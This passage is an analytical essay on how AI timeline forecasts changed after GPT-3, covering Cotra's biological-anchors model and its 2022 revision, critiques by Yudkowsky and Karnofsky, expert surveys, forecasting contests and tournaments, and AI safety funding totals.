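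Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements. According to Epoch AI, the result was a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision, and put the chance by 2036 at about 15%. She thought the model overestimated the chance for the next few years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle might intervene, and underestimated it for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

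GPT-3 could hardly have overturned this forecast, which already assumed something like it. The forecast gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020's methods, with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would produce TAI, so a funder who accepted the draft in September 2020 already thought scaling would probably work. The draft also described language models that completed programmers' code, including one OpenAI had demonstrated in May 2020.

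The year 2036 came from Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy had suspected this estimate was right and had been betting on it provisionally before her work. If she had found no plausible way to get TAI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have changed its priorities more, turning to slower projects, such as work with high-school students, and asking less of the machine-learning researchers of the day. Her 2020 forecast therefore mainly gave a fuller argument for a belief that already guided its funding.

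### The revised dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her 15% date was six years earlier than in her 2020 forecast, and her median was ten years earlier. She expected the numbers to stay volatile.

The change for 2036 is easier to judge in odds, which divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of TAI by 2036 roughly tripled, from 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. If Cotra was reasoning consistently, everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds of TAI by 2050 rose only from 1 to 1.5. The revision mostly moved TAI earlier within the next few decades, and did much less to raise the chance of TAI by mid-century.

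Cotra's new probabilities rose unevenly. She gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2026, another 5% over the next four years and 20% over the six after that. Commenters also noticed that the chance per year dropped from nearly 4% between 2036 and 2040 to 1% between 2040 and 2050. Cotra admitted that the 2026 figure looked a bit high. She defended the later drop by arguing that spending on training was rising from a low base and could not keep rising so fast. If the boom had not produced TAI by the 2040s, each further year would add less computation than the last. One commenter agreed but said nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. The general shift in her forecast is more informative than the exact years.

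### Seven reasons for earlier dates and two for later ones

Cotra listed her reasons for earlier dates roughly in order of importance. The last column of this table shows whether each reason was a new idea, a corrected number, or progress she had seen in AI.

| Reason | Effect on the date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research may be enough for TAI | Earlier | New reasoning |
| Such a model need not learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | New reasoning |
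| A scaled-up language model deserves its own anchor | Earlier | New reasoning |
| Profits and AI tools will speed up research and spending | Earlier | New reasoning |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | Observed progress |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters predicted | Earlier | Observed progress |
| Hardware in 2020 was nearly ten times better value than assumed | Earlier | Corrected input |
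| Large models need more data than assumed | Later | Corrected input |
| Language models had found few valuable commercial uses | Later | Observed progress |

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most machine-learning research and engineering. If people needed ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, and AI systems made that work ten times faster, the AI scientist would arrive in about one year. She still defined TAI by its effect on the world, but she now thought a smaller and narrower model could trigger that effect.

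Cotra's largest update is also one of her most disputable, because the example behind it assumes that researchers' labour is what holds AI back. One commenter argued that computing power was also a major limit, citing recent records on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, that had come from fairly simple methods and a great deal of computation. If that is typical, ten times as much labour would produce much less than ten times the progress.

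The second reason follows from the first. Cotra had assumed long horizons mainly because she expected that a transformative model would have to be trained to master unfamiliar skills from little experience. AI research seemed to require less of this ability. Developers could train a coding model on public code, companies' private code and records of programmers' keystrokes. Code also shows most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experiment behind the result.

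Cotra had seen little evidence since 2020 that training a model to learn efficiently would take less compute than she had assumed, and she did not count few-shot learning, GPT-3's best-known ability, as such evidence. A bilingual person who sees two sentences translated from English into French knows at once to translate the third. GPT-3 likewise already knew both languages and only had to recognize the task. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours.

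Her third change gave real weight to the idea that TAI might take about as much computation as a language model scaled up to the size of a brain. The original short-horizon anchor covered horizons from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a middle value of about 32. A language model's horizon is about one second, so the new anchor needs about 32 times less computation. That is five halvings, or 12 years of hardware progress at her assumed rate. Cotra had considered this possibility in 2020, and took it more seriously after lowering the bar for TAI.

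The fourth reason was that her 2020 forecast had simply extended past rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, which left out two ways AI could speed them up. The researcher Carl Shulman persuaded her to ask what drives those rates, and her colleague Tom Davidson worked out the details. If AI products make money, investors will pay for more research, and if AI tools do part of that research, progress will speed up again.

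Cotra considered what AI systems had actually done only after these four. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022, and her confidence rose modestly because it didn't. Scores on several benchmarks were also higher than forecasters had predicted. She was unsure how much weight to give this, since she had not followed particular abilities closely and her method was of little help in predicting them. Nobody knows, for example, how well mice would write code if they had been bred for it.

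The first of her two reasons for later dates was Chinchilla. She had assumed that the data a model needs grows as its parameters to the power 0.8, but DeepMind's result implied that it grows in direct proportion. If the two rules agree at GPT-3's size, a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 4.4 times as much data under the new one. One commenter found it odd that a discovery about how to train better models would delay anything. It pushed Cotra's dates later because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so needing more data meant needing more compute for training. A forecaster who had instead fixed a target loss would have found that Chinchilla reduced the compute needed to reach it.

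The second was the lack of commercial success. Cotra had expected personal assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex seemed to. Their absence suggested that language models were less impressive than she had thought, or harder to make money from. A commenter blamed large companies' fear of embarrassment. The release of ChatGPT three months later supported that explanation and much weakened Cotra's point.

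### How much GPT-3 accounts for

Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040 mostly for reasons other than how impressive GPT-3 was. She ranks the models released since 2020 behind four changes in her reasoning. GPT-3 accounts for even less of the move, because she knew about it before she finished the first forecast and did not regard its main result as evidence about horizon length.

GPT-3's indirect influence may have been greater. Cotra thanked Shulman, Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, for conversations behind her top two reasons, and she noted that very short timelines had become much more common around her. GPT-3 and the coding models that followed may have made some of those people think harder about automated AI research. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and can credit an argument's logic when a working example made the argument feel real.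 It isn't clear from Cotra's account how much of this happened, but GPT-3 may have mattered more than her list implies.

The hardware correction had nothing to do with new models, and it can at least be converted into years. Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to about 9.4. The number of years this takes off the forecast depends on how fast the available computation would otherwise have grown.

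| Assumption | Growth per year | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only hardware improves, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 8.1 |
| Algorithms improve at the same rate, budgets stay fixed | 1.74 times | 4.0 |
| Budgets also double every two years | about 2.5 times | 2.4 |
| Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | 3.6 times | 1.7 |

The eight-year figure, which would explain most of the ten-year change, is how long hardware alone would take to make up the difference. In Cotra's model, algorithms and budgets grow too, so a developer who starts with ten times more computation reaches the threshold only two or three years sooner, or about four if budgets have already hit their ceiling. All these figures assume steady growth and leave the required computation unchanged. On the most relevant assumptions, a mistake about 2020 prices explains perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the move.

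### Her own doubts about the revision

Cotra thought two sets of pressures might have distorted her numbers, and she could not tell which was stronger. One was what she called "sluggish updating incentives". A large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, while a small one let her hope she had been right all along.

Other pressures pushed her towards early dates. Most of her friends already believed in short timelines, which helped many of them justify devoting their careers to AI risk, and the new dates also made her own choices since 2020 look better. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had told her they were too short. Economists and most AI researchers probably would have, but she was less curious about their views than she thought she should be. She also spent far more time imagining worlds with fast AI progress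 than worlds with slow progress.

The people who influenced Cotra also talked to one another and to grantmakers. If several of them shortened their timelines together, that is weaker evidence than if each had done so independently.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the dispute. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He rarely gave numbers, though he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

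He doubted that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution was much help in estimating what a machine of a different design would need. He also expected new ideas to change the requirement in ways that a steady rate of improvement could not capture. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920, and a forecaster who had extrapolated from the efficiency of earlier machines would have missed the change. He expected AI to arrive before Cotra's median because deep learning might succeed quickly, and if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers looking hard for something better would probably find it first.

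Yudkowsky's title refers to real forecasts. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others expected AGI once a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the computation needed to find the right program, and most of her model is an estimate of that amount. This was a good answer to the earlier mistake, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's second point, that the methods would change, because her estimate assumes the efficiency of 2020's methods with gradual improvements.

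Karnofsky replied that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. He conceded a great deal in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error, or that computation was the only obstacle. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money, data and attention until some combination of them could automate research. What he took from the model was a set of limits on reasonable opinion:

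| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

His argument for the later dates is that computation will stop being scarce. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford roughly the largest training runs anyone can argue are necessary by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve any other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Anyone who still thinks TAI is unlikely by then has to name an obstacle that money and decades of research can't remove.

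This reply supports a limit on how late TAI could arrive much better than a limit on how early. A forecaster can use the cost of a crude method to estimate when that method becomes possible, and a cleverer method can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky was arguing for early dates, which an upper limit cannot rule out. Karnofsky rejected a chance above 50% by 2036 for a different, less formal reason. Every story he had heard for such an early date depended on several uncertain things all happening. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how soon unplanned discoveries were likely to come than about the model.

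The limits may have been enough for a funder, who does not need to choose between 2040 and 2050 to decide whether AI risk deserves serious money. Karnofsky still estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, the figure he had published in 2016. He regarded Cotra's forecast as the best available but suspected that it was too cautious.

### Growth rates since 2020

To check the trends Cotra projected, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) drew on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute for the largest models had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms.

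Cotra's projections for spending and hardware prices were close, but she left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was in algorithms, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year but actually improved by about 200%. She had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation successive designs needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The 2019 design needed 44 times less, which amounts to a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody had built. Later research showed that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, and matching AlexNet had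 become easy. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, but it was the smaller part of the error, because even the original study implied gains of about 68% a year, far below 200%.

Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected growth of 3.6 times a year. This figure should be treated with some caution, because it is also Crox's figure for the actual growth of computation without algorithmic gains. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year, though she expected faster growth before then. Her forecast may have been further from the truth than the comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 suggests.

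A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. The medium-horizon anchor requires a hundred billion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 used in 2020. If growth continues without a break, the year in which developers reach it is:

| Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6 times a year | 20 | 2040 |
| 10.7 times a year | 11 | 2031 |

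The slowest rate gives a forecast close to Cotra's original median, and the fastest gives one close to Crox's own result. When he put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. A rate of 10.7 can't last for decades, because the size of the economy will limit budgets, but it only has to last about one decade.

Cotra's 2022 list of reasons did not directly correct her estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress, though her fourth reason allowed that pace to rise. A commenter asked at the time whether she still believed in a doubling every 2.5 years, since newer data pointed to a doubling about every year. This input affected the forecast date more than any of the model releases she had considered. Nostalgebraist had complained that the forecast looked elaborate but depended on one or two numbers, and that the one for algorithms came from a single paper on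 image classifiers. He was right about this weakness, but wrong to think that the continued fall in hardware prices was the number that mattered most.

Alexander gives a mixed verdict on Yudkowsky. No new method had replaced deep learning by early 2026, and progress had been smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra had bet it would be. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come early by one route or another, and fast progress in deep learning now looks like the right route.

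Alexander also considers the shortest horizon anchor ruled out, because when he wrote, AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were starting to do tasks that take several hours. He seems to confuse two quantities. The evaluator METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, while Cotra's horizon length is how long a system must act during training before it gets useful feedback. A model can learn from feedback on every token and then carry out a task that takes hours, as she and Karnofsky had thought might happen. A model's ability to complete long tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that its training needed long horizons, although developers now also train models with rewards that arrive at the end of longer tasks.

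### Cotra's later timeline

Cotra has since shortened her timeline much further. Her later estimates, which she gave relative to another forecaster's, imply a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. The later estimates are for a substantially weaker milestone than TAI as she defined it in 2020, so her timeline has shortened less than a direct comparison with the earlier medians of 2050 and 2040 suggests.

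She now works at METR and has not published a full successor to her 2020 model. Her recent forecasts cover shorter periods. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged her predictions for 2025 somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. On 14 January 2026, she made predictions for software engineering by the end of that year. By March they already looked much too conservative, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said there was a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers.

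## Whether other forecasters moved, and when

Cotra's median forecast moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022. Other forecasters also moved to earlier dates, most of them in 2022. Volunteers on one forecasting site changed their forecasts sharply in response to GPT-3 in 2020, then reversed most of that change before the next generation of models appeared.

### Machine-learning researchers

In 2016 and again from June to August 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 her team contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. The team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than TAI. The team fitted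 a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

The combined forecast in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reached 50% in 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 forecast. AI Impacts described this as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years are the time that passed between the two forecasts, so new information accounts for about two years of the change.

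Small differences in wording mattered far more. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach a set percentage, and others gave the chance by a set year. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reports that the first group's answers put the 50% date 29 years away and the second group's put it 46 years away. The team also asked some people when machines could carry out every occupation, which ought to mean nearly the same thing. That date moved from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, while the date for human-level AI moved two years earlier.

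The researchers also dated 32 specific achievements. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the two rounds, and his figures show the expected year moving later for 27 of the 32, with a median slip of three years. He suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years, and would pick the same distance whenever anyone asked. Some had not kept up with the field. An AI system had beaten poker champions in 2019, and the respondents of 2022 expected this in 2027. The largest changes went the other way, on three tasks that had seemed remote:

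| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal | 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 |

Answers this loose could hide a modest change of mind, but they can still show a big one. When the same team asked again in 2023, after ChatGPT, the main 50% date came forward 13 years to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation came forward 48 years to 2116. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two and about four times as many people, so part of the shift may come from who answered. Still, no comparable shift had appeared by the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3. A 2019 survey, conducted before GPT-3, had already produced a median of about 2060, although it used a different definition.

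Respondents' views on safety changed much more than their timelines. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and the share who wanted "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. Researchers could evidently become more worried about AI without expecting it much sooner, and the same may be true of donors.

### Volunteers on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast thousands of questions, and it gives more weight to people who have been right before. The easier of its two main AGI questions is when one system will be able to pass a Turing test and the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. Alexander reports that the crowd's forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then moved back by about 15 years for no clear reason. The largest lasting shift to an earlier date came around April 2022, and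 the forecast didn't change much after ChatGPT or GPT-4. Most commenters attributed the April shift to Google's PaLM. One said that GPT-3 had made continued scaling plausible and that the new results, though predictable, removed uncertainty. Another, one of the site's top hundred forecasters, thought the crowd had been wildly out of line with the field beforehand. By the end of October 2022, the forecast was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, which also requires the system to give expert-level answers, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set.

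### Forecasts of test scores

Most forecasts of AGI cannot be checked yet, but a contest that Jacob Steinhardt began in August 2021 produced its first results within a year. Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, was one of the three researchers whose views Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. Through the forecasting company Hypermind, he had 60 to 70 people predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

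| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Google published its MATH result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they had not expected a system to pass 50% until 2025, which was about three years too late in either case.

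The contest was flawed because prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. One commenter pointed out that hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH, so forecasters should have allowed for a jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within a year.

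Even close observers who had seen GPT-3's results did not expect the models of 2022. The results had been available for more than a year when these forecasters made their predictions, yet they expected far slower progress than followed. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. Their forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and he raised his own expectations because of it.

They did not underestimate everything, as the image test shows. A larger set of forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had a similar pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the hardware and publication questions were good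 measures of AI progress. For example, one concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

Some forecasters learned from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well within his range, with MATH at 69.6%. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters again set their range for MMLU far too low.

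### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote arguments to persuade one another. Since no one could check an answer about 2060 in time to award prizes, the organisers scored long-range forecasts partly by how well each person predicted what other skilled forecasters would say. This method gives people a reason to think hard but also to stay near the consensus.

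In one question, forecasters predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming-interview problems and learn a difficult Atari game from 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only nine of those experts specialised in AI, and their median was also 2046. The requirements fall between those of the two Metaculus questions, whose forecasts were 2028 and 2040 on the day the tournament closed. The superforecasters and the Metaculus users, both practised forecasters with the same public information, therefore disagreed by at least 20 years.

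The superforecasters were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has an equally profound effect. They gave a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters' 2060 date for AGI therefore depends on one of several definitions, and the others imply much later dates.

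Their forecasts of training costs were easier to check. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts of how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was about $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. Some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters, but were persuaded during discussion to lower their forecast, which made it less accurate.

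OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the tournament closed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the model had cost more than $100 million. His figure may cover more than the computation for one training run, but the forecast for 2024 was probably already too low when the participants submitted it. They could not have known this. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that GPT-4's cost was not public in October 2022. But the participants could have seen the historical growth in spending, and their forecasts implied much slower growth.

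This disagreement about spending had a large effect on the forecast dates. When Hadshar's colleagues put the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware and other trends into Cotra's model but kept her estimates of the computation required, the median date for TAI moved to about 2080.

The participants also underestimated test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored these forecasts in 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

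| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In the first stage, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that any system would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024. Steinhardt pointed out that they had missed Minerva's score of 50.3%, which Google published around the time their answers were due. They raised the forecast later. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with views about long-term risk. The errors on AI are a reason to distrust the 2060 date, but the scores so far don't show whose long-range forecast should replace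 it.

The XPT shows that many well-informed people still had long timelines a month before ChatGPT. It had no earlier round, so we cannot tell from it how far anyone had moved since GPT-3.

### Three forecasters who gave dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Matthew Barnett published timelines between 2020 and 2022. Kokotajlo and Lifland later worked together at the AI Futures Project, and the dates for both come from the project's history of their forecasts.

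| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median | What he credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About 2050, early 2020 | 2030, November 2020 | No recorded reason |
| Kokotajlo | 2029, early 2022 | 2027, December 2022 | Mostly further thought |
| Lifland | 2060, 2021 | 2050, July 2022 | MATH and MMLU results, further thought and Kokotajlo's work |
| Barnett | Much later than 2047, no figure given | 2047, December 2022 | ChatGPT, his own model and further thought |

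Kokotajlo probably shortened his timeline a good deal in 2020, though the record doesn't show why. The shift in his median from 2050 to 2030 in the months around GPT-3's release looks like the strongest evidence that GPT-3 changed a forecaster's timeline, but the two dates measure different things. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* inferred the 2050 median from a single forecast, a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change how AI turns out, and this might come before AGI. Some of the 20-year difference may therefore reflect the change of question.

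Kokotajlo was more explicit about 2022, when he started work at OpenAI. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he said the job had changed his forecast mainly because it made him sit down and build models of the question again, and much less because of anything he learned there. He added that people often revise their forecasts around the time of a striking event because the event gets them talking, even when the arguments are what change their minds. So when a forecast changes just after a new AI model appears, the model may have influenced it less than the timing suggests.

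Lifland is the clearest example of a forecaster who changed his mind because of results in 2022. His timeline had been about the same as Karnofsky's, partly because he assumed people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He then entered Steinhardt's contest and, like the crowd, badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In July 2022 he moved his median to about 2050 and gave a 20% chance by 2036. He still thought a few surprising scores should not count for too much, because earlier Metaculus forecasts had, if anything, overestimated progress.

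In April 2022, Barnett was sceptical enough of short timelines to offer bets against people who held them. By December he had reconsidered, and he listed his reasons in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022). He had thought language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the answer, but using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this barrier was weaker than he had supposed. He had also built his own model, which had a median of 2037, and had come to think that AI might speed up AI research and that companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years, down from 20. He was forecasting a year in which world output grows by more than 30%, which is a demanding target, so his timeline for AGI could have been much shorter.

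Barnett had tried GPT-3 earlier but was never good at writing prompts for it. He realised from ChatGPT that the underlying model was stronger than he had thought, though he did not think ChatGPT had important new abilities. GPT-3 may therefore have changed his mind after all, two and a half years after its release and through a product that was easier to use.

### GPT-3's delayed influence

The forecasts of 2021 do not show a general revision in response to GPT-3. Kokotajlo's had shifted, but Lifland's and those in Steinhardt's contest had not, and the Metaculus crowd had moved back towards its old date. The larger shift came in 2022, and GPT-3 contributed to it. Its results had suggested a trend, and the models of 2022 gave doubters a reason to believe that the trend would continue. The two influences can't be separated using any forecaster's dates, because the later results persuaded people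 partly by confirming the earlier ones.

The movement in 2022 may also look more widespread than it was, because people who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't. Barnett mentioned that neither the economist Robin Hanson nor those who already expected TAI within 5 to 15 years had moved. Kokotajlo had not updated his Metaculus forecast for about two years when he returned to it in April and May 2022. If others did the same, part of that spring's fall in the Metaculus date came from opinions that people had formed much earlier and only then entered. The surveys, by contrast, reach people who may never have considered the question. Only about 45 of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so most of the comparison is between different people.

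The forecasters did not reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Lifland started from Cotra's report and gave some weight to the arguments of Kokotajlo, who had also influenced Cotra. Barnett changed his forecast partly because almost everyone else was changing theirs, after allowing for a bandwagon effect. XPT teams cited Cotra and Karnofsky when they argued for early dates.

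In 2021, funders could find outside support for short timelines from a few individuals such as Kokotajlo, but not from AI researchers in general or the people paid to forecast AI test scores.

### Funders as sponsors of forecasts

Funders could also influence the forecasts, because they paid for some of this work. The Future Fund encouraged Grace's 2022 survey and was expected to pay for it, but FTX went bankrupt first. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and thanks Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, and Cotra for help, discussion or encouragement. People at two of the largest funders therefore knew about the survey and wanted it to happen. Open Philanthropy supported AI Impacts in June 2022, the month the survey opened, and later gave it $345,000 for an expert survey.

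Open Philanthropy also paid for Steinhardt's contest, probably through the $147,180 contract recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021). Steinhardt guessed that its support mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a rival company with a different pool of forecasters. A sponsor's choice of platform can affect the forecasts even if the sponsor never comments on the numbers.

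There is little sign that sponsors got the short timelines they might have wanted. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated progress on mathematics and exams, and Grace's respondents put human-level AI nearly four decades away. Funders probably influenced the forecasts more through which questions people studied and how many people had time to study them. Kokotajlo's remark about sitting down to think suggests that paying people to think about timelines may itself lead some of them to revise their dates.

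Open Philanthropy did not pay for the XPT. In December 2022, two months after the forecasting ended, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's later work. In 2023 it also awarded the institute $75,000 for its report on the tournament. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) called the report the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

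## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy awarded about two-thirds of its 2022 AI safety funding before Cotra published her revised forecast, which gave earlier dates, in August. The grant records are less useful for judging whether GPT-3 made a difference, because a few very large awards largely determine the yearly totals.

### Totals by funder

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* draws on the funders' public databases. It counts work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money comes from Open Philanthropy, so the overview subtracts those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total and counts the money only when the fund spends it.

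| Funder | Average year before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $48 million | $46 million | $64 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $6 million | $30 million | $13 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1 million | $4 million | $4 million |

The averages in the first column come from the overview's cumulative totals of about $336 million, $53 million and $10 million. Each is the total minus the 2023 figure, divided by the funder's active years (2017 to 2022, or 2019 to 2022 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund). The averages are rough, but they show how much the field depended on one donor couple before 2023.

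In 2022, Open Philanthropy published 47 awards under its heading for AI risk, worth $72 million. Its awards under that heading from 2017 to 2021 totaled about $218 million, or $44 million a year, so the 2022 total was about two-thirds above the earlier average.

The AI safety total depends heavily on how grants are categorized. Open Philanthropy files grants for building up the effective altruism movement separately, and in 2022 these also came to about $72 million. Some of them clearly helped AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field, received $2 million, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, received $4.5 million. Counting half of this second category as AI safety would raise the 2022 total by half.

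AI companies' own spending is also missing. The overview estimates that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). That is too large to leave out of a total for the field, but it provides little information about donors.

Funders also post some grants late and never publish others, as commenters pointed out on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of grants across effective altruism. The total for the most recent year in any series is therefore likely to be too low, and researchers will tend to underestimate any recent upturn.

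### When one award makes a year

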